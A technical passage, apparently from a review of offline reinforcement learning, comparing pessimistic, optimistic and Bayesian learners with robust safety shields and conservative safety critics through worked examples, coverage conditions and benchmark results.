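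That conclusion relies on the ratio of two losses that may both be negligible. In the proof's example, with 400 records of the rarer arm, the greedy rule picks the wrong arm with a probability of at most about 10⁻²³. The table is a better argument against a universal default, because the wrong choice there leads to a loss of 0.39.

### A standard that favours pessimism

To distinguish between the rules, Xiao and colleagues divide the loss on each problem by the problem's difficulty, which they measure as the error a good estimator would make in predicting the best arm's value, given which arm is best. This ratio is at most a constant times sqrt(log n) for the lower confidence bound, where n is the total number of records, but it can exceed sqrt(log n) by any factor for the greedy and optimistic rules.

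The two-action example shows why, if we measure difficulty by the typical error of a plain average. When B is the better action, the average of its four records has a typical error of about 0.40, so the pessimist's loss of 0.39 is no larger than the difficulty. When A is better, the average of its 10,000 records has a typical error of about 0.008. The optimist then loses 49 times that amount, and the greedy rule loses 11 times that amount.

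This criterion rests on the assumption that missing a good action is excusable when the action has few records but not when it has many. That is sensible if the goal is to find the best policy the data can support, but less convincing if the behaviour policy was poor and the goal is to improve on it. Rashidinejad and colleagues make a related choice when they hold the coverage coefficient C\* fixed, since a fixed C\* limits how rare the best action can be. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025) point out in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* that this is why the results of Rashidinejad and colleagues do not contradict those of Xiao and colleagues.

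A more practical defence of pessimism comes from comparing the learner with the behaviour policy, which is often the policy already in use. For a single decision, Sentenac and colleagues show that the pessimistic rule falls short of the behaviour policy by at most about Σ√n_i/n, while the optimistic rule can fall short by about 1/√n_min, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the two-action example, these values are 0.01 and 0.5. This difference matters to a hospital replacing a treatment policy that works tolerably well.

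Pessimism loses this advantage if the learner keeps making decisions and learning from them. Over T further decisions, the optimistic rule's worst-case loss relative to the best arm eventually grows like √(kT), while the pessimistic rule's grows in proportion to T because it may never try the best arm again. Sentenac and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm that explores only when its past earnings leave a large enough safety margin, and otherwise follows the lower confidence bound. *Bayesian Design Principles for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends choosing each action with the probability that it is the best one.

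*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls optimism counterproductive when the agent cannot collect new data. This is a good reason not to add a bonus offline, but it does not justify subtracting a penalty. The argument also depends on the agent learning nothing after deployment.

### Planning over all plausible models

An agent usually observes what happens after it acts, even if nobody retrains it. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, argue that offline training should prepare it to use those observations. A worst-case planner chooses the policy π that maximises

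min over M of J_M(π),

where M ranges over the models consistent with the data and J_M(π) is the return of π in model M. A Bayesian planner starts with a prior probability for each model, updates it with the dataset, and maximises

E_M[J_M(π)],

the average return under the updated probabilities.

One of their examples is a room with four doors, only one of which is unlocked. A picture indicates the unlocked door, but the agent has seen too few pictures to read every new one correctly. Suppose it gives the doors probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A policy that depends only on the current state tries the most likely door and, if it is locked, keeps trying it forever, so it fails 60% of the time. A policy with memory moves on to the next door and eventually gets out.

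In a known MDP, an agent gains nothing from remembering past observations, because the current state contains everything relevant. With limited data, however, the agent does not know which MDP it is in, and past observations help it find out. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best memoryless policy can do far worse on average than the best adaptive one.

This example is an argument for memory rather than against pessimism, since a worst-case planner with memory would also try all four doors. A different example isolates the effect of pessimism. Suppose an agent has 100 decisions to make. A familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5, and an untried one always gives either 0.2 or 0.8. A worst-case planner assumes 0.2, never tries the new action and collects a total of 50. An adaptive agent tries it once and keeps whichever action is better, collecting 80 if the new action is good and 49.7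 if it is bad. Trying the new action raises the expected total if the chance that it is good is above 1%. With only one decision, that chance would have to be above 50%.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, ran a version with random payoffs and a dataset that contained only the familiar action. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, the agent never tried the other action. Without a penalty, the agent earned slightly less when the other action was worse and much more when that action was better.

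Defenders of pessimism reply that a Bayesian average is only as good as its prior. The data contain nothing about the untried action, so the 1% or 50% has to come from the prior. In practice, it usually comes from a set of neural networks, whose disagreement about unfamiliar actions depends partly on how they were initialised. A worst-case planner doesn't need these probabilities, but it still needs a rule for which models count as plausible.

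Early results were also modest. In 2022, Ghosh and colleagues trained an adaptive agent on 1,000 mazes. It solved 79% of new mazes, while a conservative version solved 75%. With 200 training mazes, the two agents solved 31% and 23%. On the D4RL robot tasks, the improvement was relatively minor. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that those datasets seldom leave an agent with several clearly different hypotheses to choose between.

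### Recent methods without an uncertainty penalty

Removing the penalty brings back the inflated values it was meant to prevent. NEUBAY, an algorithm by Ni and colleagues, controls them differently. It trains 100 models of the environment, picks one at random for each imagined path, and lets a policy with memory act in it for as long as the models remain reliable. If the path lasts H steps, the training target is the sum of the imagined rewards plus γ^H times the estimated value of what follows. That estimate is the part most prone to inflation. With γ = 0.99, its weight falls from 0.95 after five steps to 0.05 after 300.

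NEUBAY ends a path early if its models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. MOReL also cuts off such paths, but it then assigns a very low reward, whereas NEUBAY uses its ordinary value estimate from that point. Most earlier methods kept paths short to stop model errors from building up. When a stricter limit on disagreement made NEUBAY end paths sooner, its average score on 12 locomotion datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

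The table compares NEUBAY with the best conservative method on each benchmark. For the robot hand and the ant mazes, the comparison includes only methods that learn a model.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| D4RL ant mazes | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

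NEUBAY is behind on all four averages, but it set new records on 7 of the 33 datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets from poor behaviour policies, 5 of the 7 with middling quality and moderate coverage, and only 3 of the 15 with middling quality and narrow coverage.

Adding a penalty to NEUBAY gives a more direct test, since everything else stays the same. On the 12 locomotion datasets, mild penalties left the average score almost unchanged, at 79.8 and 80.4, and the strongest lowered it to 57.4. The effect varied widely between datasets, and no single setting suited them all. On one dataset for the hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, while in the ant mazes every penalty lowered scores sharply. Ni and colleagues chose two other settings for each dataset by running the policies in the real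 environment, as many of their competitors do, so a user with only offline data might not match these scores.

It is unclear how much of NEUBAY's performance comes from adapting. Removing the agent's memory lowered the average on D4RL locomotion from 80.1 to 75.8 but raised it on NeoRL from 64.7 to 66.8. Part of the reason may be that the benchmarks, as *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* notes, rarely measure whether a policy improves through later interaction. The paper also acknowledges that some conservatism may still be necessary, and that guarantees for policies that discover good untried actions remain largely an open problem.

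In *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that a method they call pessimism-free averaged 91.2 on 18 D4RL locomotion datasets, against 88.2 for the best method they compared it with. On the 12 datasets that Ni and colleagues also used, its average works out at 84.0, about the same as the 83.6 of VIPO, a conservative method that Lin and colleagues did not include in their comparison.

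The label "pessimism-free" is also somewhat misleading, because the method penalises the policy for departing from the behaviour policy, although it does not penalise uncertainty. When Lin and colleagues removed this penalty, scores fell by 5% to 79%. The learned policy has no memory, so the results do not test the argument for adapting after deployment. The method's model probabilities are not an ordinary Bayesian update on observed transitions, because they favour models that agree with the learner's current value estimates. *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models* (2026) extends the Bayesian approach to several agents acting together.

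### Why the objections are weaker against shields

The comparison by Xiao and colleagues gives a loss of 0.39 from too much caution the same weight as a loss of 0.39 from too little. Under a safety specification the two errors are not equivalent, because blocking a safe action only loses some reward, while allowing an unsafe one breaks the guarantee.

A shield with such a guarantee must be pessimistic about untried actions. Suppose it must allow an unsafe action with probability at most δ, whatever the environment. If the data contain no record of an action, and nothing else reveals whether it is safe, then any given dataset is as likely if the action is safe as if it is unsafe. The shield therefore allows the action with the same probability in both cases, so it allows even a safe action with probability at most δ. Only outside knowledge can change this, such as the known graph that lets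 the shield of Galesloot and colleagues allow the river route.

A shield that averages over models gives a different kind of assurance from a robust one. Suppose ten models of a new drone route are equally plausible. The risk of a crash on each flight is zero under nine of them and 40% under the tenth. The average is 4%, so a shield that used averages would allow the route if the limit were θ = 0.05. For a single flight, 4% is the right figure for anyone who trusts the ten models. But an operator planning 1,000 flights faces a one-in-ten chance of about 400 crashes, unless someone stops the flights. A robust shield would block the route because the risk exceeds the limit under one plausible model.

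Adapting after deployment also requires the agent to survive its mistakes. In the example with 100 decisions, trying a bad action reduced the total reward by only 0.3. If it instead destroyed the drone and ended all further reward, the agent would receive 80 in the good case and nothing in the bad one, against 50 for staying with the familiar action. The trial would be worthwhile only if the good case had a probability above 62.5%, up from 1% in the original example. Bayesian planning becomes more cautious when mistakes are irreversible, but if the good case had a 70% probability, it would still accept a 30% chance of losing the drone. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest restoring uncertainty penalties where safety is critical.

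Some violations are much less serious than others. The media player that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested does no lasting damage if it overuses its fast download mode once. In such cases, a shield based on an average over models may be acceptable, and learning from a few violations may be better than blocking every doubtful action.

The Bayesian objection also applies fully to the choice among actions that a shield already allows. Suppose the river route offered an extra reward of unknown size, such as a second parcel to deliver. The graph shows that the worst outcome is a return to the depot, so trying the route once would risk little. An adaptive agent could try it and use it again if the reward was large, whereas a learner that ranked actions by count-based lower confidence bounds would keep going round the buildings.

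## What the data must cover for pessimism to cost nothing

A pessimistic learner and a robust shield can use the same records but need different information from them. The learner compares actions with one another, while the shield compares each action with a fixed limit, so data that make pessimism harmless in one may be of little use to the other.

Jin and colleagues show that a policy learned with value pessimism loses at most twice the expected penalty along a good policy's path, so it is near-optimal if the data cover that path well. A similar condition for a state-by-state robust shield follows from the definitions in a few lines, but it is not a published theorem.

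### A condition for the shield

Suppose the intervals contain the true transition probabilities. Let w(s,a) be the largest total-variation distance between the true transition probabilities of the state-action pair (s,a) and any others that its intervals allow. For any policy σ, let P_σ(s) be the true chance of meeting the specification from state s, and let L_σ(s) be the lowest chance that the intervals allow.

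Start with a single step. L_σ always lies between 0 and 1, so two distributions at distance w can disagree about its average by at most w. Replacing the worst-case probabilities with the true ones therefore raises the average of L_σ at the next state by at most w(s,a), which means that

L_σ(s) ≥ E[L_σ(s′) − w(s,a)],

where the average is over σ's choice of action and the true next state s′. The same inequality holds at s′, at the state after it, and so on until the run reaches a target or an unsafe state. At that point L_σ and P_σ agree, because both are 1 or both are 0. A run that never reaches either counts as a failure under the specification ¬unsafe U goal, so it adds nothing to P_σ. Putting the steps together gives

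L_σ(s) ≥ P_σ(s) − E_σ[Σ w(s_t,a_t)],

where the sum follows σ's path in the true MDP. The worst-case safety of a policy is at least its true safety minus the errors it can expect to meet on the way.

The shield judges an action by the continuation that is safest in the worst case, so its figure for the action is at least as high as the one for any particular σ. It therefore allows action a in state s if some continuation σ satisfies

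P_σ(s,a) − E_σ[Σ w(s_t,a_t)] > 1 − θ,

where both terms now begin with action a in state s. In other words, the accumulated error has to be smaller than the amount by which a followed by σ is safer than the specification requires.

With the drone's original data, for example, the error for going round is zero because it can lead only to the yard, and the error for crossing the yard is 0.058 after 900 crossings. Subtracting 0.058 from the true chance of a safe delivery, 0.98, gives 0.922, exactly the worst-case chance that the shield calculated. In other cases the inequality can be loose, so the shield may also allow actions that fail this condition.

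Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove a coarser version in an appendix. They replace w with its largest value over all pairs and multiply that by a bound on the expected length of the run. Their proof compares the true run with a worst-case run step by step. While the two visit the same states, they are equally safe, and at each step the chance that they separate is at most the largest error. Like their bound on lost reward, this version depends on the worst-recorded pair, so it can't be used to tell which records matter.

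For rewards, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh prove in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) that a policy's return under any plausible model differs from its true return by at most 2γR_max/(1 − γ) times the expected discounted sum of the model errors at the state-action pairs the policy visits. Their bound for a planner that trusts the estimated model instead depends on the largest error over all state-action pairs, much like the coarse bound for shields.

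### Every state, and not just the average

The conditions for the learner and the shield look more alike than they are because both add up errors along a path. The examples from here on use Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.0005 for each interval, which divides a total of 0.05 equally among 100 transitions. The half-width after n records is then 2.04/√n.

The bound for value pessimism is an average, so a rarely visited state hardly affects it. Suppose that one in every 1,000 decisions of a good policy falls in a particular state, that C\* is 10, and that the dataset contains a million transitions. By the definition of C\*, the dataset then has, on average, at least 100 records of the good action in that state. With 100 records the penalty there is 0.20, but the state adds only 0.0002 to the average penalty.

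A state-by-state shield tests the action in that state separately, and the test is the same however rarely the state occurs. If the action could crash and has a safety margin of 0.02, the half-width has to fall below 0.02, which takes 10,368 records. At the same visit frequencies, the dataset would need about 104 million transitions to include that many records.

If the shield allows another action in the rare state, the agent's expected loss while the block lasts is at most the probability of reaching that state times everything it could still have earned. That loss may be negligible, in which case the block rules out the good policy but leaves one almost as good. The problem is bigger if the shield blocks every action there, because the shield of Galesloot and colleagues then has to use its fallback and loses its guarantee.

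More data would not prevent some of these failures. A policy can meet the specification from the initial state and still reach, once in 1,000 runs, a state where even the safest action leads to a crash half the time. This adds only 0.0005 to the policy's overall risk, but no action in that state would pass the test for θ = 0.05, even if the shield used the exact probabilities.

The shield with a risk budget avoids this problem because it limits the total risk from the start. If its bound β is exact, it allows any policy whose true risk plus accumulated error, both measured from the start, is at most θ. As in value pessimism, this sum is an average, so a rare state counts only in proportion to how often the policy visits it.

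### A margin to spare

The accumulated error is never less than zero, so an action with no safety margin can't pass however much data there is. The drone's gap is an example, because it only just meets the threshold for θ = 0.1. As long as a robust shield's intervals contain the truth, its worst-case figure for the gap is at most 0.90, and Galesloot and colleagues require a figure strictly above the limit.

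Value pessimism causes no such sudden loss. Telling two actions of nearly equal value apart also takes a lot of data, but choosing the wrong one loses very little reward. An agent behind a shield can lose much more, because an action's distance from the risk limit is unrelated to its reward, so the most valuable action in a state may have the smallest safety margin.

Comparing actions with each other also cancels the uncertainty they share. Petrik and colleagues describe two policies that behave identically in a poorly understood later state, where the outcome is either 10 or −10. Before reaching that state, one policy earns 1 more than the other in a state where the model is precise, so it is better by 1 whichever outcome is true. A method that compares this policy's worst case, −9, with the other's best case, 10, still rejects it. Comparing the two policies under the same model before taking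 the worst case gives the right answer.

This cancellation happens automatically in pessimistic value iteration. If two actions lead to the same uncertain state, that state's low value reduces both estimates equally and leaves their order unchanged. A shield also lowers both actions' estimated safety equally, but it then compares each result with 1 − θ, so it may block both. This is why the shield with θ = 0.05 blocked every action for the drone, while a learner with the same records still ranked going round first.

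### A safe way to continue

The policy σ in the shield's condition only has to be safe and well covered by the dataset, so it need not be the one the agent will follow. Suppose the specification counts an emergency landing as reaching a target, and the dataset contains thousands of successful landings from a certain point on the route. The shield can then allow the drone to fly to that point, even if the dataset doesn't record what the best policy does next. A landing earns no reward, so the same records would do little to make a pessimistic learner fly there.

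If the data cover the good policy well, and that policy is safe by a wide enough margin from each state it reaches, the shield can test each action by assuming the agent will keep following the policy afterward. The shield then needs no records of any other policy. A bolder policy may take an acceptable risk now and plan to take another later. In that case, the shield allows the current action only if the data also cover a safer way to continue. The later risk must still pass its own test when the agent reaches it.

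### A well-rewarded action with a rare crash

An example shows how much the two requirements can differ. An agent has one decision to make. Action a is safe and always gives a reward of 0.6. Action b gives a reward of 1 unless it crashes, which happens 2% of the time and gives 0, so its expected reward is 0.98. With θ = 0.05, b is safe enough. We can compare how many records of b each kind of pessimism needs, assuming that the observed crash rate equals the true one.

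The learner prefers action b once the lower bound 0.98 − 2.04/√n exceeds 0.6, which takes 29 visits, but the shield doesn't allow b until the bound exceeds 0.95, which takes 4,608. Between those two counts, a shielded agent has to take action a and gives up 0.38, although the data already show that b is better.

Both numbers come from the same formula. To show that an average lies above a limit, when it really does so by a gap g, Hoeffding's inequality requires

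n > log(2/δ) / (2g²).

The gap is 0.38 for the learner and 0.03 for the shield, a ratio of about 12.7. The two counts differ by the square of that ratio, about 160. A larger model raises both counts by the same factor. With 10,000 transitions to cover instead of 100, they rise to 45 for the learner and 7,167 for the shield.

(In practice, 29 visits can't include a crash rate of exactly 2%. With no crash the learner switches to b after 26 visits, and with one crash after 31, so the approximation does little damage.)

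The learner can also need more data than the shield. If a were worth 0.97, the learner's gap would shrink to 0.01 and it would need 41,471 visits, nine times as many as the shield. But it would then lose only 0.01 by choosing a. The shield needs many visits because the safety margin is small, and it loses a lot of reward in the meantime because the difference in reward is large. That combination is likely wherever a specification allows only a few per cent of risk.

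### What tighter intervals save

The figure of 4,608 is so high partly because Hoeffding's inequality is loose for probabilities as small as 2%. *What Are the Odds?* (2024) describes it as the usual choice for building interval MDPs and recommends sharper alternatives, including the Clopper–Pearson interval. Galesloot and colleagues chose Hoeffding's inequality for its simplicity and acknowledge that tighter intervals may be possible.

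With Clopper–Pearson intervals and the same δ, the shield allows b after about 550 visits, 11 of which ended in a crash. The learner gains less from the change because its gap was already wide. It switches to b after 17 visits if none ended in a crash, or 22 if one did. The shield still needs roughly 25 to 30 times as many visits as the learner, down from 160 times, because it has to estimate b's crash probability much more precisely.

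The choice of interval matters even more on long runs. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, a crash is possible at each one but almost never happens, and θ is again 0.05. The errors must total at most 0.05, so each step can contribute at most 0.0005. Hoeffding's inequality then requires about 16.6 million records of every pair on the path. The Clopper–Pearson interval requires about 16,600, a thousand times fewer, if none of them ended in a crash.

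Adding up the errors less crudely helps a shield very little, because a shield needs the total error to be small, and small totals barely change. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) improves a standard result on how errors in a model accumulate over a run. If each step's error is at most d, the true and modelled distributions over states keep at least a fraction 1 − d of their overlap at every step. After T steps they can therefore differ by at most 1 − (1 − d)^T, where simple addition gives T·d. Over 100 steps, this lowers the bound from 1 to 0.63 when d is 0.01, but only from 0.05 to 0.049 when d is 0.0005.

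### A gap in the records further on

So far the shield has needed more records of the action in question, but sometimes no number of those records is enough. Suppose b never crashes. 94% of the time it gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and the other 6% of the time it leads to a state c. The agent has only one action in c, which in fact always gives a reward of 1 and is harmless. But the dataset contains nothing about that action, perhaps because a different operator takes over in c and keeps separate logs, and the designer has cautiously marked a crash as possible there in the graph.

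The true value of b is 1, so it is perfectly safe. But b leads to c 6% of the time, and in the worst case the agent always crashes there. Even with unlimited records of b, its worst-case safety is therefore at most 0.94, and the shield requires more than 0.95. In terms of the condition, the error in c is close to 1, so it contributes about 0.06, which exceeds the safety margin of 0.05. If b led to c only 4% of the time, the shield would eventually allow it, after more than 41,000 visits.

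Value pessimism also gives c the worst possible value, 0. But b is still worth 0.94 on that assumption, so the learner prefers it to a after 36 visits. The missing data do little damage because c adds its full penalty of 1 only 6% of the time. After 1,000 visits to b, its own penalty is 0.064, which brings the expected total to 0.124. The theorem of Jin and colleagues limits the learner's loss to twice that total, or about 0.25. Choosing a would lose 0.4, so the learner must choose b.

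With no records from c, C\* is infinite, so the rates that Rashidinejad and colleagues derive from it provide no guarantee. Value pessimism is still harmless here, which shows that single-policy coverage, though sufficient for harmlessness, isn't necessary.

Without data from c, no number of extra visits to b would make the shield allow it. With 100 records of the action in c, none ending in a crash, the worst-case chance of staying safe there rises to 0.80, and the shield then allows b after only 121 visits.

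They are not enough in c, where 0.80 is still well below 0.95. The action there would pass its own test only after 1,659 records without a crash. Until then, the shield has to use its fallback in c, without the guarantee.

A shield with a risk budget recovers much of the lost reward, but the agent still cannot take b every time without data from c. After 1,000 visits to b and with no data from c, the worst-case risk of b is 12.4%, so an agent with a budget of 5% can take b on about 40% of its runs and a on the rest. Unlimited records of b would raise that share to at most 83%.

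### An untried action that cannot go wrong

The disagreement can also go the other way. Suppose nobody has ever tried b, and the known graph shows several possible outcomes for it, all safe. In fact, b always gives a reward of 1. The shield allows b immediately, as it did the drone's river route.

A learner that relies on counts won't choose the untried action. In the bandit algorithm of Rashidinejad and colleagues, an untried action gets an estimated reward of 0 and a penalty of 1. Its lower bound is therefore −1, below the 0.6 for a, so the algorithm chooses a. The loss is 0.4, and more data from the same behaviour policy will never reduce it.

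The shield's condition, as it stands, wrongly suggests that the shield should block b as well. With no records, the intervals allow almost any probabilities, so w may be close to 1 and leave nothing of b's safety. The reason is that the derivation treated every misplaced bit of probability as though it turned a certain success into a certain failure. In fact, moving probability from one outcome to another changes the worst-case safety by at most the difference between those outcomes. The inequality therefore still holds if w(s,a) gives way to

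w(s,a) · (largest L_σ(s′) − smallest L_σ(s′)),

where s′ ranges over the possible successors. If all the successors are equally safe, the second factor is zero and the shield needs no records of the action at all. The same correction covers the river route, whose two possible outcomes, the yard and the depot, have the same worst-case safety of 0.922.

Part of this contrast comes from the information each method is given. A learner that also had the graph and the rewards could value b by its worst possible outcome. If every outcome had a reward of 1, it would take b even with no records of it. Usually the graph helps less with rewards than with safety, because equally safe outcomes can easily have different rewards. If the rewards of b's possible outcomes ranged from 0.2 to 1, this learner would still refuse b, and the shield would still allow it.

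If the designer's graph omits a way to crash, the shield will allow b, and there will be no records that could reveal the mistake. Even when the graph is right, a learner that ranks actions by counts will not use b, so the loss remains 0.4.

### When each kind of pessimism is harmless

Some losses would remain even with perfect coverage. Heck and colleagues give an example with known probabilities in which a shield that guarantees the safety of the whole run can allow either of two policies, but not both. They call a shield saturated if allowing any further policy would break its guarantee. An MDP generally has many saturated shields. They all give the same guarantee, and all allow more than the shield that Heck and colleagues call pessimistic. The designer's choice among them may therefore determine whether the best policy is allowed.

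The table omits such cases and lists what each method requires of the data. The "good policy" is near-optimal among the policies that meet whatever specification applies.

| Method | Harmless when | Discards good behaviour when |
|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence bounds on value, using counts | The penalties along the good policy's path are small on average, even if a few rare pairs have no records | A good action has few or no records and a better-recorded alternative has a higher lower bound |
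| CQL with a fixed α | The behaviour policy took the good actions often enough for the chosen α | The behaviour policy took a good action only rarely, however large the dataset is |
| State-by-state robust shield with a known graph | In every state that matters to the good policy's return, its action has a safe continuation with an accumulated error smaller than the safety margin | The safety margin is too small for the number of records, or the action leads too often to a poorly recorded state where a crash is possible |
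| State-by-state robust shield without a graph | The same condition holds, and the records are numerous enough to rule out hidden transitions | Either of the same problems occurs, or the good policy depends on an unvisited pair |
| Robust shield with a risk budget | The good policy's true risk plus its accumulated error, measured from the start, is at most θ, and β is close to exact | That total is well above θ, or the data cannot certify any policy from the start, in which case there is no shield |

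## Whether value pessimism can do the work of a shield

A learner that keeps to actions well covered by its data may seem to need no separate shield, at least if the people who collected the data were careful. Some of the best evidence for this comes from agents trained on deliberately wrong rewards. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* reported in 2023 that these agents often performed well and avoided accidents, even though their rewards did not encourage this.

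### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

The researchers took standard datasets, kept the states and actions, and replaced every reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms. The table gives average D4RL scores for two of these algorithms, CQL and the provably pessimistic ATAC. Hopper and walker episodes end when the robot falls, while HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps.

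| Dataset | Data average | ATAC, true reward | ATAC, zero | ATAC, negated | CQL, true reward | CQL, zero | CQL, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium policy | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 91.5 | 85.0 | 55.0 | 89.0 |
| Walker, medium policy | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 72.7 | 81.4 | 2.0 | 14.5 |
| Hopper, replay of training | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 48.1 | 79.7 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 41.0 | 75.2 | 81.2 | 42.4 |

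In the medium hopper data, the robot stayed up for 457 steps on average. ATAC, trained on those data with a reward that penalised both staying upright and moving forward, kept it up for 998 of a possible 1,000 steps. On the replay data, ATAC with the negated reward still kept the hopper up for 910 steps but scored less than half as much as with the true reward. The replay data came from many policies and contained many ways of staying up, including slow ones. On HalfCheetah, where the robot never falls, ATAC with wrong rewards scored below the average of its training data.

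CQL was much less reliable. With zero rewards, the walker it trained fell after 105 steps on average, compared with 840 in the data. A method can therefore be conservative about single actions and still fail to keep a robot from falling.

The researchers also chose the strength of pessimism for each dataset and each wrong reward by running the policies and comparing their true scores. Someone without the true reward could not have done this.

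### Why staying within the data can be enough

In the theorem behind these results, pessimism acts as a hidden constraint. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm has to do well under every reward function that matches the data, including those that are extremely low outside it. One of these is r̃ − λc, where r̃ is the reward in the dataset, whether or not it is correct, λ is a large number, and c(s,a) is 1 for state-action pairs outside the data and 0 for all others.

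Suppose the learned policy π̂ comes within E of a policy π† that never leaves the data, when both are judged by this reward. Let V_r̃ be a policy's return under r̃, and V_c its expected discounted number of steps outside the data. Then V_r̃(π̂) − λV_c(π̂) ≥ V_r̃(π†) − E, which gives

V_c(π̂) ≤ [V_r̃(π̂) − V_r̃(π†) + E] / λ.

This simplified version of the proof explains the results with zero rewards. If r̃ is zero everywhere, leaving the data brings no reward, so the two returns cancel and only E/λ remains. Otherwise, a large enough reward can outweigh the pessimistic penalty for leaving the data. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the returns can differ by up to 200, and λ has to be at least 4,000 to guarantee that V_c stays below 0.05, even if E is zero.

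Whether staying within the data is useful depends on the data. The theorem accounts for this with ε, the largest loss of any policy that maximises the wrong reward while staying within the data. The learned policy loses at most ε plus a term that shrinks with more data and stronger pessimism. If an optimal policy collected all the data, ε is zero, because every policy that stays within the data is then optimal.

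Poor data can also have a small ε if the bad runs are short. The researchers' example is a grid with a key to reach and lava to avoid. Runs that touch the lava stop early, while a run that reaches the key counts as lasting forever. Jin and colleagues' pessimistic value iteration gives the lowest possible value to whatever follows the end of a short run, so it reaches the key with any of the three wrong rewards. A policy that only copies the data fails because a sequence of recorded actions can still lead to a state where the records stop.

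"Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning" proves that several algorithms have this instinct, including MOReL, the filter of Liu and colleagues and the lower-bound rule of Rashidinejad and colleagues. The proofs do not cover CQL, which is consistent with its falls in the walker task.

### When the data contain accidents

The safety guarantee requires that the data contain only safe states and that some safe policy can stay within them. The original hopper and walker datasets did not meet this requirement because they included falls, so a robot could fall and stay down without leaving the states in the data. The researchers had to delete the transitions in which the robots fell before training on wrong rewards.

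The researchers tested the same idea on 16 tasks from an offline safety benchmark, deleting every transition that carried a safety cost and then training ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. ATAC kept its total cost within the limit on nine tasks and PSPI, another provably pessimistic method, on six. The best specialised safe algorithm for each task did so on seven. These results are impressive for methods not designed for safety, but they do not guarantee it. On the four tasks that involve driving in circles, ATAC and PSPI had costs between 2.4 and 6 times the limit, although the filtered data contained no unsafe transitions. The researchers suspect that safe behaviour is hard to learn from these datasets, since the specialised methods struggled too.

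Deleting accidents also requires somebody to label them. Without labels, a learner can learn that an accident is bad only from the reward, and more data can make it less safe. With the drone's original rewards and discounting, rewards range from −10 to 10, so the earlier penalty is scaled to 30/√n. After 1,000 flights in the original proportions, the lower bound is 5.9 for going round and 5.0 for the gap, so the drone goes round. But the gap's true value is higher, and from about 14,000 flights onwards its lower bound is higher too, so the drone flies the gap every time and crashes on one flight in ten. A shield with θ = 0.05 would block the gap at every stage.

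The designer could raise the penalty for a crash. The penalty in this example is 10, and the best policy goes round once it exceeds about 13.8. But that threshold depends on the discount factor and the reward for a delivery, so the designer can't work it out from the 5% limit alone.

### Estimating harm on the high side

A more direct solution is to estimate the risk of harm separately. The error allowance must then be added rather than subtracted, as it is for a reward, because a low estimate of harm is optimistic. The pilots crashed on 10 of their 100 flights through the gap, so with an allowance of 0.15, a cautious estimate of the risk is 0.25. Subtracting the allowance would bring the estimate down to zero, and the untried roofs would look perfectly safe. A robust shield is already pessimistic in the right direction because it uses a low estimate of the chance of staying safe.

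*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applied this to CQL. Its safety critic is a network that estimates the probability of a catastrophic failure and learns only from a signal that a failure has occurred. The training loss is the CQL loss with the sign of the penalty reversed, so it raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy favours and lowers that of recorded actions. The agent draws an action from its policy and takes it only if the estimate is at or below a threshold. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times, and if no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

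The threshold is (1 − γ)(χ − F), where χ is the permitted probability of failure and F is the failure rate in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and F = 0.01, it is only 0.0002. If F exceeds χ, the threshold becomes negative, and the agent normally has to take the least risky action it has drawn.

The reversed loss has a weakness that matters more for a filter than for a learner. In a table, it gives each action the estimate

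Q_C(s,a) = estimated risk + α · (π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1),

where π is the current policy and β the behaviour policy. As with CQL's values, the caution holds only on average, and the estimate is too low for any action that π takes less often than the behaviour policy did. Suppose the current policy flies the gap on 1% of flights, against the pilots' 10%, and α is 0.06. The critic then puts the gap's risk at 0.10 − 0.054 = 0.046, and a filter with a fixed limit of 0.05 would let it through. That is not enough for a shield, which checks actions one at a time.

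Bharadhwaj and colleagues do prove a bound. With high probability, each updated policy fails with a probability of at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2η) · γ · M/(1 − γ)²,

where ζ is the sampling error in the failure rate, Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the extra risk of the policy's actions, η limits how much the policy may change in one update, and M is the largest extra risk the new policy takes on in any state. With γ = 0.99, η = 0.01 and M = 0.1, the last term is 140. The bound is then informative only if Δ is about 1.4, which is more than the whole range of a probability. The direction of the result is sensible, since more overestimation means fewer failures, but the numbers do not certify anything at ordinary discount factors.

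In 2020, Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the critic on five simulated tasks, including pushing a block without toppling it and making a four-legged robot walk without falling. It reduced failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better rewards. Even with χ set to zero, there were quite a few failures early in training, which the researchers attribute mainly to errors in the half-trained critic. The critic also needs examples of failures before it can predict any.

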